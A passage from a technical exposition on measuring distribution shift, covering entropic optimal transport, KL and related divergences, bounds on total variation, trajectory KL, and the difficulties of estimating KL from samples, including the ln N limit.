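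The sliced distance almost misses other changes. If Q "reshapes" all 768 features by replacing each with +1 or −1 at random, the Wasserstein distance is about 17.6. But a random projection adds up so many small contributions that the result is nearly normal, so the sliced distance is only about 0.0005. The max-sliced distance is at least 0.54, because its candidate directions include single features. But finding the best direction is difficult, and the usual local search had no formal guarantee before the 2022 analysis of sliced distances. A flexible search can also find directions in which two samples differ only by chance.

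### Entropy-regularised versions

Entropic regularisation keeps whole situations but changes what counts as the best plan. It minimises

E_γ d(x, y) + ε × KL(γ, independent pairing)

The second term is the KL divergence of the plan from one that pairs situations from P and Q at random, so a larger ε favours more spread-out plans. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the best plan by starting with a table of the values exp(−d(x, y)/ε). It rescales the rows to match the probabilities under P, then the columns to match those under Q, and repeats until both fit. *Stability and Sample Complexity of Divergence Regularized Optimal Transport* (2022) lists the benefits of adding this term as easier computation, better estimation rates, and plans that change less when the environments or the ground distance change slightly.

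The spreading means that even identical environments have a positive cost. If P and Q both produce 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best plan with ε = 1 swaps 27% of the probability for no reason, so the average distance moved is 0.27. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this. In the version from *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017), it is

2 W_ε(P, Q) − W_ε(P, P) − W_ε(Q, Q)

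where W_ε is the average distance moved under the regularised plan.

According to *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn divergences* (2018), the sampling error in estimating the regularised quantity falls like 1/√n, as it does for MMD, but with a constant that depends on 1/ε. This error does not include the difference between the regularised quantity and the Wasserstein distance. For the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, *Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2019) cites a rate of n^(−2/d) when d is above 4, under a mild smoothness assumption. At that rate, halving the error in 10 dimensions takes 32 times as much data.

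The choice of ε also determines which distance the result resembles. *The Born Supremacy* (2019) describes the Sinkhorn divergence as interpolating between the Wasserstein distance and MMD. The formula above approaches twice the Wasserstein distance as ε goes to 0. As ε goes to infinity, the plan pairs situations at random and the formula becomes the energy distance. For "shifted", these two limits are 1.0 and 0.140.

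Before the correction, W_ε is the transport cost of a valid plan, so it is at least the Wasserstein distance and still bounds how much the average of any function with slope at most 1 can differ between the two environments. The corrected value is not guaranteed to be such a bound. In "shifted", half the corrected value of 0.140 is 0.07, but the means differ by 0.5.

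## What KL divergence measures and when it is infinite

KL divergence measures how strongly, on average, a situation indicates which environment it came from. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it does not depend on how far probability has to move. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951 as the average information per observation for distinguishing between two hypotheses.

### Average evidence per observation

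The KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = E_P ln( p(x) / q(x) )

Suppose an observer sees a situation x and doesn't know whether it came from P or Q. By Bayes' rule, seeing x multiplies the odds in favour of P by the density ratio p(x)/q(x). The ratios for independent situations multiply, so their logarithms add. KL(P‖Q) is the average amount each situation adds to the log odds when P is the true source. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

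For the day-and-night camera, a night frame multiplies the odds in favour of Q by 4, and a daytime frame multiplies them by 2/3. If the frames come from Q, the average evidence in favour of Q is 0.6 ln(2/3) + 0.4 ln 4, or about 0.311 nats per frame. Starting from even odds, the average log-odds reach the equivalent of 1,000 to 1 after about 22 frames. If the frames come from P, the average evidence in favour of P is 0.226 nats per frame, and reaching the same odds for P takes about 31 frames.

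In the "shifted" case, ln(p(x)/q(x)) = 0.125 − 0.5x. Its average under P is 0.125 nats, and the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) under Q is also 0.125 nats. A single observation is weak evidence of which distribution it came from, because about 40% of the values from P lie above 0.25, where they favour Q.

For any two normal distributions,

KL(P‖Q) = ln(σ_Q / σ_P) + (σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²) / (2σ_Q²) − ½

For two normal distributions with equal variances, KL divergence is half the square of the difference in means, with that difference measured in standard deviations. A shift of 1 standard deviation gives 0.5 nats, but two successive shifts of 0.5 give only 0.125 nats each, or 0.25 in total. KL divergence therefore violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

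KL divergence is also not symmetric. In the glare example, where the standard deviation is 1 in P and 2 in Q, KL(P‖Q) is 0.318 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.807. KL(Q‖P) is larger because Q sometimes produces extreme readings that are much less likely under P. A reading of 4, for instance, is about 200 times as probable under Q as under P.

### Which direction to compute

The direction of KL divergence can matter a lot. In "Rare new inputs", Q produces the value 10 about once in a thousand situations, and P never does. At every value that P produces, the density ratio p/q is 1/0.999, so KL(P‖Q) is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. An observer who sees a thousand situations without a 10 gains only about one nat of evidence for P. But KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because a single 10 rules out P.

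KL(Q‖P) averages over situations from use, Q, and is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to something that has zero probability in training, P. KL(P‖Q) is infinite when training contains situations absent from use, which is often harmless. If a site runs the camera only by day, KL(P‖Q) is infinite because the test bench includes night frames, while KL(Q‖P) is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. The finite value follows from a rule in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012). If one environment is another restricted to a set of situations A, its divergence from the larger environment is minus the logarithm of the probability that the larger one gives to A.

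A finite KL(Q‖P) also limits how common a rare kind of situation can become. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) proves that, for any set of situations S and any t above 1,

Q(S) ≤ t × P(S) + KL(Q‖P) / ln t

Suppose S makes up one situation in a thousand under P, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.125 nats. Setting t to about 16 gives the tightest bound, which is that S makes up at most 6.1% of situations under Q. In "shifted", the true maximum is about 0.5%, reached when S is the set of values above 3.09.

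But a finite value doesn't mean that a training sample covers what happens in use. Suppose the rare new inputs are normally distributed around 10 with variance 1, instead of all being exactly 10. P now gives a tiny positive density to each of them, so KL(Q‖P) falls from infinity to about 0.042 nats. Nearly all of the new inputs are still above 7, and even a billion situations from P would almost certainly contain nothing that high.

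*A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) points out that KL divergence compares all the probabilities that two distributions assign and does not measure how much of one distribution's support lies within the other's.

### Infinite KL and finite distances

The KL divergence between "Reshaped" and P is infinite in both directions, because the two values of "Reshaped" have probability zero under P. The mean-difference distances for the same pair are finite: 1 for total variation, about 0.54 for Wasserstein, 0.209 for MMD with h = 1, and 0 for the raw mean distance.

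The argument for an infinite value is that no amount of data from P shows what a system does in a situation that P cannot produce. Reweighting the training data can't help, because the data contains no examples of that situation. If the new situation is a road sign that means "bridge closed", someone should find out about it however rarely it appears, and KL(Q‖P) is infinite even if the sign's probability under Q is one in a billion.

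The argument for finite values is that a new situation may be almost the same as an old one. Suppose a thermometer in P records only even hundredths of a degree and the one in Q only odd hundredths. KL is infinite in both directions, though the readings may differ by just 0.01 degrees. Infinite values also can't rank environments, since KL is infinite whether one situation in a billion is new or all of them are.

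*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws training positions on a grid with probability proportional to exp(−αd²), where d is the distance from the centre, and test positions with probability proportional to exp(αd²). As α grows, training positions concentrate at the centre and test positions at the edge. In the limit, the supports are disjoint, total variation is 1 and KL is infinite. For any finite α, every position is possible in both environments, so KL is finite and still distinguishes degrees of separation. On a five-by-five grid, raising α from 1 to 2 increases total variation only from 0.963 to 0.9994, while the KL divergence of training from testing rises from 6.4 to 15.2 nats.

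An infinite value is therefore useful if an example really never occurs in P, but not if it is missing only because of how someone recorded the data. According to Arjovsky, f-divergences suit cases where both environments contain the same possible examples with slightly different probabilities.

### From KL to total variation

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on total variation:

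TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

For "shifted", a KL divergence of 0.125 nats means total variation is at most √(0.125/2) = 0.25, so no failure rate can differ by more than 25 percentage points between the two environments. The true total variation is 0.197. Total variation is symmetric, so an analyst can use whichever direction of KL is smaller. For "rare new inputs", KL(Q‖P) is infinite and gives no limit, but KL(P‖Q) gives a limit of 0.022. The true total variation is 0.001.

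Pinsker's limit reaches 1 at 2 nats, and from there on it is empty, because total variation can never exceed 1 anyway. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality stays below 1 for every finite KL:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( 1 − exp(−KL(P‖Q)) )

| KL (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.343 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.930 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 0.99998 |

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's bound is the tighter of the two up to 1.594 nats. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves another exponential bound, in which 1 − TV is at least 0.692 × exp(−KL). At 2 nats, it lowers the upper limit on TV from 0.930 to 0.906, but it is looser than both of the other bounds when KL is small.

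When the failure rate under P is known, the data-processing inequality gives a tighter limit on the failure rate under Q than Pinsker's inequality does. If each failure rate is treated as a yes-or-no distribution, the KL divergence between them can't exceed KL(P‖Q). For example, if a classifier fails 5% of the time under P and KL(P‖Q) is 0.1 nats, it fails at most 20.6% of the time under Q, whereas Pinsker's inequality allows 27.4%. If it fails 10% of the time under P, the limit under Q is 28.2%.

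The classifier that does better under P also has the better worst case. Arjovsky cites a general result by Hu and colleagues that, for classification error, ranking classifiers by their worst case over all environments within a given f-divergence of P gives the same order as ranking them by their error under P. An engineer who knows only that Q is close to P in KL therefore has no reason to choose any classifier other than the one that does best under P.

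Pinsker's inequality also doesn't limit the gap between two environments' averages of an unbounded quantity, such as repair costs. *FAST* (2025), a paper on selecting small training sets, constructs environments whose KL divergence from a standard normal shrinks to zero while the gap in the third moment grows without limit. Each environment is a standard normal with a small share of situations drawn instead from a normal distribution centred on M, and the share shrinks as M grows. With a share of one in 100,000 and M = 100, KL is at most 0.05 nats and the third moments differ by about 10. With a share of one in ten billion and M = 10,000, KL is at most 0.005 nats, but the third moments differ by about 100.

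### Trajectories and the chain rule

For an agent that follows the same policy in P and Q, the logarithm of the density ratio between trajectories is a sum of terms that come only from the environments:

ln( p(trajectory) / q(trajectory) ) = ln( p(s₀) / q(s₀) ) + sum over t of ln( p(sₜ₊₁ given sₜ, aₜ) / q(sₜ₊₁ given sₜ, aₜ) )

Averaging both sides over trajectories from P gives the chain rule. The KL divergence between trajectories is the KL divergence between starting states, plus, for each step, the average KL divergence between the two distributions of the next state:

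KL(trajectories) = KL(s₀) + sum over t of E_P [ KL(next state given sₜ, aₜ) ]

If the starting states have the same distribution and every step contributes 0.01 nats, the KL divergence over 1,000 steps is 10 nats. A difference of 0.01 nats is small, and could come from a simulator whose prediction of a robot's next position is off by 0.14 standard deviations of the normally distributed noise in the robot's movement. But an observer who sees all 1,000 steps of a real trajectory gains, on average, enough evidence to multiply the odds in favor of the real robot over the simulator by about 22,000.

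*World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* (2026) derives the same linear growth when comparing a real environment with a world model, a learned model that predicts what happens next. If the distribution of states in the real environment stays the same from step to step, each step adds the same amount to the KL divergence of real trajectories from modelled ones. In the opposite direction, the average is over states that the model generates, so the amount added per step can change as the model's trajectories drift.

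Additivity is useful because whole trajectories almost never repeat, but single steps can be compared across many trajectories. An engineer can calculate each step's contribution, see which parts of a task account for most of the divergence, and add the contributions up to get the exact total. Most other measures don't add up this way. For 100 independent draws from "shifted", KL is exactly 100 times its value for one draw, or 12.5 nats. The squared Hellinger distance is 0.0615 for one draw, and adding it up 100 times gives 6.15, although its maximum is 2, so the sum is only an upper limit. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), on training agents from imperfect expert feedback, includes a proof that splits a Hellinger distance between trajectories into steps, then has to switch to KL divergence to recombine them.

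The same additivity makes whole-trajectory KL large for long tasks, even when the environments differ only slightly at each step. Ten steps at 0.01 nats each add up to 0.1 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to 0.22. At 200 steps the limit reaches 1, which is the maximum total variation, so it rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit at 1,000 steps is 0.99998, which is no more useful in practice. The task may still go equally well in both environments, since an observer can often recognise the simulator from details that don't affect the robot.

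*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same growth when comparing two versions of a language model over a long response. It uses the smallest of three upper bounds on total variation: 1, Pinsker's bound for the summed KL, and the number of steps multiplied by the largest total variation at any step. The third can be much tighter when the difference is a rare event. For 100 independent draws from "rare new inputs", the third bound is 0.1 and Pinsker's is 0.22, while the true total variation is 0.095, the chance that at least one draw is a 10.

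Comparing environments whose tasks have different lengths requires either the KL per step or trajectories cut to the same length. The KL also depends on the policy, because the chain rule weights each difference between the environments by how often the agent reaches it. The delivery robot's corridor is lit in P and dark in Q, so the trajectory KL is infinite even if the robot enters the corridor in only one episode in a thousand.

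### Jensen–Shannon, chi-squared and Rényi divergences

Several relatives of KL divergence treat missing support and large density ratios differently. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each environment with M, an equal mixture of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The support of M includes everything that P or Q can produce, and neither density is more than twice M's. The result is symmetric, finite, and at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

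The chi-squared divergence of Q from P is the average of (q/p − 1)² under P. It grows with the density ratio q/p, while KL divergence grows with the ratio's logarithm, so a few situations with very large ratios can dominate the chi-squared divergence.

Rényi divergences form a family with an adjustable order α:

D_α(Q‖P) = ln( ∫ q(x)^α p(x)^(1−α) dx ) / (α − 1)

van Erven and Harremoës show that the value never falls as α rises, and that α = 1, taken as a limit, gives KL divergence. Order 2 gives ln(1 + chi-squared), and the limit of infinite order gives the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For orders between 0 and 1, the divergence is infinite only when P and Q have no overlap at all. From order 1 upwards, any probability that Q gives to situations impossible under P makes it infinite.

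The table gives each divergence of Q from P. The last column is for the version of "rare new inputs" whose new values are spread around 10.

| Measure | Shifted | Reshaped | Rare new inputs | Rare new inputs, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.030 | 0.693 | 0.00035 | 0.00035 |
| Rényi, order ½ | 0.0625 | infinite | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| KL | 0.125 | infinite | infinite | 0.042 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.25 | infinite | infinite | 86 |
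| Chi-squared | 0.284 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 × 10³⁷ |

Jensen–Shannon and low-order Rényi divergences mostly measure how much probability has changed, so a new danger that appears once in a thousand situations barely affects them. Chi-squared and high-order Rényi divergences are sensitive to the most extreme probability ratio, so they are useful for finding such dangers but summarize other differences poorly. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon are f-divergences that never exceed 1 and ln 2, respectively, even when the supports are disjoint, contrary to Arjovsky's claim that every f-divergence then becomes arbitrarily large.

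### Changing the representation

Like every f-divergence, KL divergence stays the same under any one-to-one change of representation. The same is true of Rényi divergences of every order from 0 upwards, because they satisfy the data-processing inequality, as Van Erven and Harremoës prove.

Replacing every value in "shifted" with its exponential leaves the KL divergence at 0.125 nats, even though it stretches large values far more than small ones. An analyst therefore doesn't have to choose units or decide how much one degree counts against one step of brightness. However, KL can't reflect how close situations are to each other, because a one-to-one change can move neighbouring situations arbitrarily far apart without changing the divergence. Rounding is not one-to-one, so storing the thermometer readings to the nearest tenth of a degree could turn an infinite KL divergence into a small one.

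## Estimating KL divergence from samples

KL divergence is the average logarithm of a density ratio, so it is easier to estimate when the analyst can compute that ratio. Language models assign probabilities to text, so the analyst can compare two of them by averaging the log ratio over text sampled from the first. The densities are unknown when comparing two collections of driving footage, so the analyst has to estimate the ratio too, and a few rare situations can account for most of the result.

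### When both densities can be computed

A language model gives a probability to every text it could write. If two test benches use different language models to imitate users' messages, anyone with access to both models can compute both densities. The standard estimator draws M texts from P and averages their log ratios:

estimate of KL(P‖Q) = (1/M) × sum over i of ln( p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ) )

This estimate is right on average, and its variance is the variance of a single log ratio divided by M, the number of draws. For "shifted", a single log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10 draws, the standard error is 0.16, which is larger than the true value of 0.125. About one estimate in five is then negative, even though KL divergence is never negative. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes 1,600 draws.

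Even when both densities are known, the estimate can be wrong if the sample misses the situations that contribute most of the divergence. In the version of "rare new inputs" whose new values are spread around 10, KL(Q‖P) is 0.042 nats, and nearly all of it comes from one situation in a thousand, where the log ratio is about 43. A sample of 1,000 from Q contains no such situation 37% of the time, and the estimate is then −0.001.

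In 2020, John Schulman proposed adding q/p − 1 to each log ratio. This term ensures that no sample contributes a negative value, and it averages 0 under P if every outcome possible under Q is also possible under P. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, calls this estimator k3 and the plain log ratio k1. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), k3 is often preferred because it has lower variance.

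Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the opposite. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, then estimated its KL divergence from the model before that training, averaged over 512 prompts. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation across repetitions.

| Estimator | 1 text per prompt | 10 texts per prompt |
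|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's, full weight on the extra term | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Schulman's, best weight on the extra term | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact calculation at every token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The trained model rarely writes negative reviews, but the original model often did. When a negative review appears in the sample, the ratio q/p is enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical errors in computing this ratio.

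Both papers can be right, because the effect of the extra term depends on how far apart P and Q are. For "shifted", the term cuts the variance of a single-draw estimate from 0.25 to 0.034. If the shift is 2 instead of 0.5, it raises the variance from 4 to about 50. For two normal distributions with equal variances, the extra term lowers the variance of the estimate only when KL is below about 0.63 nats.

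Amini and colleagues propose the improved estimator in the last row of the table. Before a language model picks its next token (a word or part of one), it computes the probability of every token it could pick. The plain estimator uses only the two models' probabilities for the token picked. The improved one computes the exact KL divergence between the models' next-token distributions at each position and adds these up over the text. By the chain rule, this sum equals, on average, the KL divergence between the models. It is never negative, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than the plain estimator's. In their experiment, the variance fell by about half with little extra computation, since the models compute the probabilities anyway. The same method works for a robot's trajectories if the distribution of the next state is available from both simulators.

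### Histograms and the population stability index

With only samples, the simplest approach is to sort situations into bins and put each bin's share into the KL formula. Banks do this with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the data used to build a credit model with current data. If pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of bin j under P and Q,

PSI = sum over j of (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln( pⱼ / qⱼ ) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

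Multiplying out the bracket gives the two KL divergences. For the day-and-night camera, PSI is 0.226 + 0.311, or about 0.54.

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 means a significant change that requires action. "Shifted" has a PSI of exactly 0.25 before binning, so the upper cut-off corresponds to a shift of half a standard deviation. In *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, Yurdakul and Naranjo object that people use these cut-offs without considering how often they give the wrong answer. Other sources use different cut-offs for a significant change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, uses 0.2, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) uses 0.10.

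No fixed cut-off can suit every sample, because chance differences between the bins raise the index. With n situations from P, m from Q and B bins, the PSI of two identical environments approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by 1/n + 1/m. Its expected value is therefore

(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With 100 bins and 1,000 situations from each environment, the expected value is 99 × 0.002 = 0.198. An analyst who raises an alarm at 0.2 would do so in about half of comparisons between identical environments. With 10 bins, the expected value falls to 0.018.

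In *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model*, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) show that a single KL divergence has half this expected value and the Jensen–Shannon divergence has an eighth of it. They checked the approximation by simulating 10,000 pairs of samples with 10 bins, and the average PSI was 0.0183. This is close to the 0.018 that the formula gives for 1,000 situations in each sample, but they state a sample size of 500, for which the formula gives 0.036. They recommend at least 400 situations from each environment and an expected count of at least 5 in every bin.

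In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) replaces the fixed cut-offs with one calculated from this distribution. For a false alarm rate of 5% with 1,000 situations in each sample, the cut-off is 0.034 with 10 bins and 0.246 with 100. Ba also warns against treating the sample from P as P itself. With five categories and equal sample sizes, that mistake raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31%.

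With large samples, the rule of thumb can instead dismiss a real difference. With 10 bins and a million situations from each environment, a PSI of 0.05 is certainly not due to chance, but the rule calls it little change. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) finds that the fixed cut-offs lead banks to rebuild models too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

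Using fewer bins reduces differences due to chance but can hide real ones. If we sort "shifted" into two bins, above and below 0, its true PSI falls from 0.25 to 0.155. With many features, even two bins per feature is too many. Splitting each of 768 features in two gives 2⁷⁶⁸ combinations, nearly all of them empty in any sample. Analysts therefore usually compute PSI one feature at a time, which misses changes in how features occur together.

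### Empty bins

If a bin contains situations from one sample and none from the other, the estimated PSI is infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant c to every count. Suppose 20 of 1,000 situations from P are at night, and none of the 1,000 from Q are. The table shows the PSI after adding c to the day and night counts for Q.

| Constant c | PSI | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
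| 1 | 0.057 | Little change |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | Little change |
| 0.01 | 0.152 | Moderate change |
| 0.000001 | 0.337 | Significant change |

Every row uses the same data, which show that night is rarer in Q than in P, but not how much rarer. If the true share of night were 2% in P and 0.3% in Q, the PSI would be about 0.03, and a sample of 1,000 from Q would still contain no night situations about 5% of the time. If the true share in Q were 0, the PSI would be infinite. The choice of constant determines where in this range the estimate falls.

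Other remedies also have drawbacks. Dropping the infinite term gives a PSI of 0.0004, as if almost nothing had changed. Merging the empty bin with its neighbour can hide the change completely. Both Ba and Karasan and Hekimoğlu prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence when bins may be empty, since it stays finite without an added constant (0.007 nats in this example). But it is a different quantity, so an analyst who needs KL to bound a failure rate can't simply substitute it.

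Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, prove that every estimator of KL divergence has infinite worst-case error at every sample size, even with only two categories. Suppose P produces A and B equally often, and Q produces A with probability either e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or 1/2,000. A sample of 100 from Q will practically never contain A in the first case, and will lack it 95% of the time in the second. The samples from Q are therefore usually identical in the two cases, but KL(P‖Q) is about 499 nats in the first and 3.1 in the second.

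Estimation becomes possible if the analyst can put a limit f on the density ratio p/q. For k categories, with n situations from P and m from Q, Bu and colleagues show that the best possible estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of about

( k / (n ln k) + kf / (m ln k) )² + (ln f)² / n + f / m

up to a constant factor and under some conditions on the sizes. The squared bracket comes from bias and the rest from variance. With 100 categories and ratios of up to 50, kf / ln k is about 1,100 and k / ln k is about 22. The sample from Q therefore has to be much larger than the sample from P, because the formula for KL(P‖Q) divides by probabilities under Q. For KL(Q‖P) the roles swap, which is convenient when training data are plentiful and data from use are scarce.

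Smoothing doesn't quite reach this best error because its bias terms aren't divided by ln k. The optimal estimator gains that factor by replacing the logarithm with a polynomial for categories with small counts.

### Nearest neighbours

For continuous features, an analyst can avoid bins by looking at how tightly situations cluster. Where P is dense, a situation from P has other situations from P close by. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, analyse an estimator based on this idea:

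1. For each situation xᵢ from P, find the distance εᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other situations from P.
2. Find the distance νᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour among the situations from Q.
3. With n situations from P, m from Q and d features, compute

estimate of KL(P‖Q) = (d/n) × sum over i of ln( νᵢ / εᵢ ) + ln( m / (n − 1) )

The formula works because the density near xᵢ is roughly the share of situations in a small ball around xᵢ divided by the ball's volume, which grows as the radius to the power d. When we divide one such density by the other, everything cancels except the distances and the sample sizes.

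For the sensor readings 7, 0 and 3 in P and 5, 2 and 4 in Q, with k = 1, the distances ε within P are 4, 3 and 3, and the distances ν to Q are 2, 2 and 1. The average of ln(ν/ε) is −0.73, and adding ln(3/2) gives an estimate of −0.33. A negative estimate is unsurprising with only three readings from each distribution. Repeated values are a worse problem. If the readings are 0, 1 and 2 in P and 2 and 3 in Q, the reading of 2 in P has a distance of zero to Q, and the estimate is minus infinity. Rounded measurements and duplicated video frames can cause this.

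Zhao and Lai show that, for smooth distributions in d dimensions with tails like those of a normal distribution, the bias of the nearest-neighbour estimator falls roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)) when both samples have size n. At that rate, halving the bias takes 64 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 10¹¹⁶ times as much in 768. For distributions with sharp edges, such as uniform ones, the rate is about n^(−1/d). They also prove that no estimator can do much better than the nearest-neighbour method in the worst case.

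The variance falls much faster, roughly as 1/n in any number of dimensions. This result requires the ratio p/q to be bounded, but even for "shifted" the ratio grows without limit as x falls. When Zhao and Lai simulated normal distributions with different means, the variance fell more slowly, at about n^(−0.94) with one feature and n^(−0.81) with three.

The estimator can also return an ordinary-looking number when the true value is infinite. If Q is "reshaped" and k = 1, distances from P to Q stay about the same as the samples grow, while distances within P shrink. With equal sample sizes, the estimate of KL(P‖Q) rises by about 2.3 nats with every tenfold increase in data. An analyst can check for this by computing the estimate on subsamples of several sizes.

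### Variational lower bounds

A third approach turns estimation into a search over functions. The Donsker–Varadhan formula is

KL(P‖Q) = sup over f of [ E_P f − ln E_Q e^f ]

The Donsker–Varadhan expression, E_P f − ln E_Q e^f, resembles a mean-difference distance, with ln E_Q e^f in place of E_Q f. Every bounded function f gives a value no greater than the KL divergence, and the log density ratio, which may be unbounded, gives the KL divergence itself. In "shifted", for example, f(x) = −x/4 gives 0.094 nats, while f(x) = −x/2 gives the full KL divergence of 0.125 nats.

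Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan proposed a version without the exponential:

KL(P‖Q) = sup over f > 0 of [ E_P ln f − E_Q f + 1 ]

Here the maximizing f is the density ratio itself. With either formula, the analyst trains a neural network to maximize the bracketed expression on part of the data, then computes it on the rest.

With exact averages, the bracket never exceeds the KL divergence, but an estimate from a sample can. Suppose a flexible network learns to output 100 for every situation in the sample from P and 0 for every situation in the sample from Q. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate is then 100 nats, even if P and Q are identical. Held-out data expose this kind of memorising, but they don't reveal when the estimate is wrong because the sample lacks rare situations. McAllester and Stratos (2020) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that extremely rare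 situations can dominate the average of e^f under Q. If f reaches 100 in one situation in a million, those situations add e¹⁰⁰ / 1,000,000 to the average, but a sample of 1,000 from Q will almost certainly contain none of them. The second formula has the same weakness, since a density ratio can also be enormous in situations that Q rarely produces.

MINE, a well-known neural version of the first formula, came with a theorem that it needs only a moderate amount of data. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof, which applied a standard inequality for bounded quantities as if e^f had the same range as f. With the correct range, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the bound on f.

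### The ln N limit

McAllester and Stratos then proved that the problem affects every method. Suppose an analyst knows P completely, has N independent situations from Q, with N at least 2, and uses a procedure B to compute a lower bound on KL(P‖Q) from the sample. Suppose also that B is distribution-free, meaning that for every pair of environments the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, whatever Q is, B gives a value above ln N with probability at most 4δ.

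The proof compares Q with a mixture that contains a small share of P:

Q′ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P

First, Q′ is close to P in KL divergence. Its density is at least p(x)/N everywhere, so the ratio of p to that density is never more than N. The average of its logarithm is therefore at most ln N:

KL(P‖Q′) ≤ ln N

Second, a sample from Q′ often looks exactly like a sample from Q. To draw a situation from Q′, we can draw from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The probability that all N draws come from Q is

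(1 − 1/N)^N ≥ 1/4

For large N, this probability is about 37%. When it happens, the sample has exactly the distribution of a sample from Q.

Third, B must also be correct for Q′. Let b be the probability that B gives a value above ln N on a sample from Q. On a sample from Q′, B gives such a value with probability at least b/4, because at least a quarter of those samples are indistinguishable from samples from Q. Any value above ln N is wrong for Q′, and B is wrong with probability at most δ, so b/4 ≤ δ and therefore b ≤ 4δ.

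With 1,000 situations from Q, the largest KL divergence anyone can certify this way is 6.9 nats, and with a million it is 13.8. Each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as much data. This limit holds even when the true KL divergence is infinite. If a road sign appears in use but never in N training situations, we can't conclude that its probability in training is zero, only that it is probably not much more common than one in N.

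*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the limit for an analyst who has only samples from both environments. This analyst can't do better than one who knows P, since a sample from P contains less information than P itself. For KL(Q‖P), the size of the sample from P sets the limit.

Long tasks reach the limit quickly. Certifying a KL divergence of 10 nats between the real robot's 1,000-step trajectories and the simulator's would take at least 22,000 whole trajectories. Estimating each step separately can require fewer, but only under an assumption about how each step depends on earlier ones.

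The theorem limits what an estimator can guarantee, but an estimate of 50 nats can still be correct without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos themselves recommend an estimator with no guarantee for measuring large values of mutual information, a special case of KL divergence. It fits probability models to the data and subtracts one estimated entropy from another, so its accuracy depends on how well the models fit.

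Some researchers avoid the limit by measuring something else. Ozair and colleagues replace KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance. Estimates of that distance also converge slowly when there are many features, but they search only over functions that a neural network can represent, with a penalty on steep slopes. *Limit Distribution Theory for f-divergences* (Sreekumar, Goldfeld and Kato, 2022) adds the same normally distributed noise to both environments before comparing them. If P always produces 0 and Q always produces 0.01, KL is infinite, but with noise of standard deviation 0.1 it is 0.005 nats. Under conditions on P and Q, the error in estimating the noisy KL falls as 1/√n when the environments differ, and resampling the data gives valid confidence intervals. The analyst has to decide how much noise is reasonable. By the data-processing inequality, the noisy KL is never larger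 than the original.

### Why a difference in means is easier to establish

Suppose P has 1,000 independent normal features with variance 1, and Q is the same except that every mean is 0.2 higher. Each feature contributes 0.2² / 2 = 0.02 nats, so KL(P‖Q) is 20 nats. To certify that value without assumptions, we would need at least e²⁰ (about 500 million) situations from Q.

The raw mean distance between the same environments is √(1,000 × 0.2²), or about 6.32. With 1,000 situations sampled from each, the corrected squared distance averages the true value of 40, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The estimated distance is therefore usually within 0.1 of the true distance.

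The mixture from the proof explains the difference. Replacing a thousandth of Q with situations from P lowers the KL divergence from 20 nats to about 6.9, but lowers the mean distance only from 6.325 to 6.318. The same replacement changes the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 by at most 0.001.

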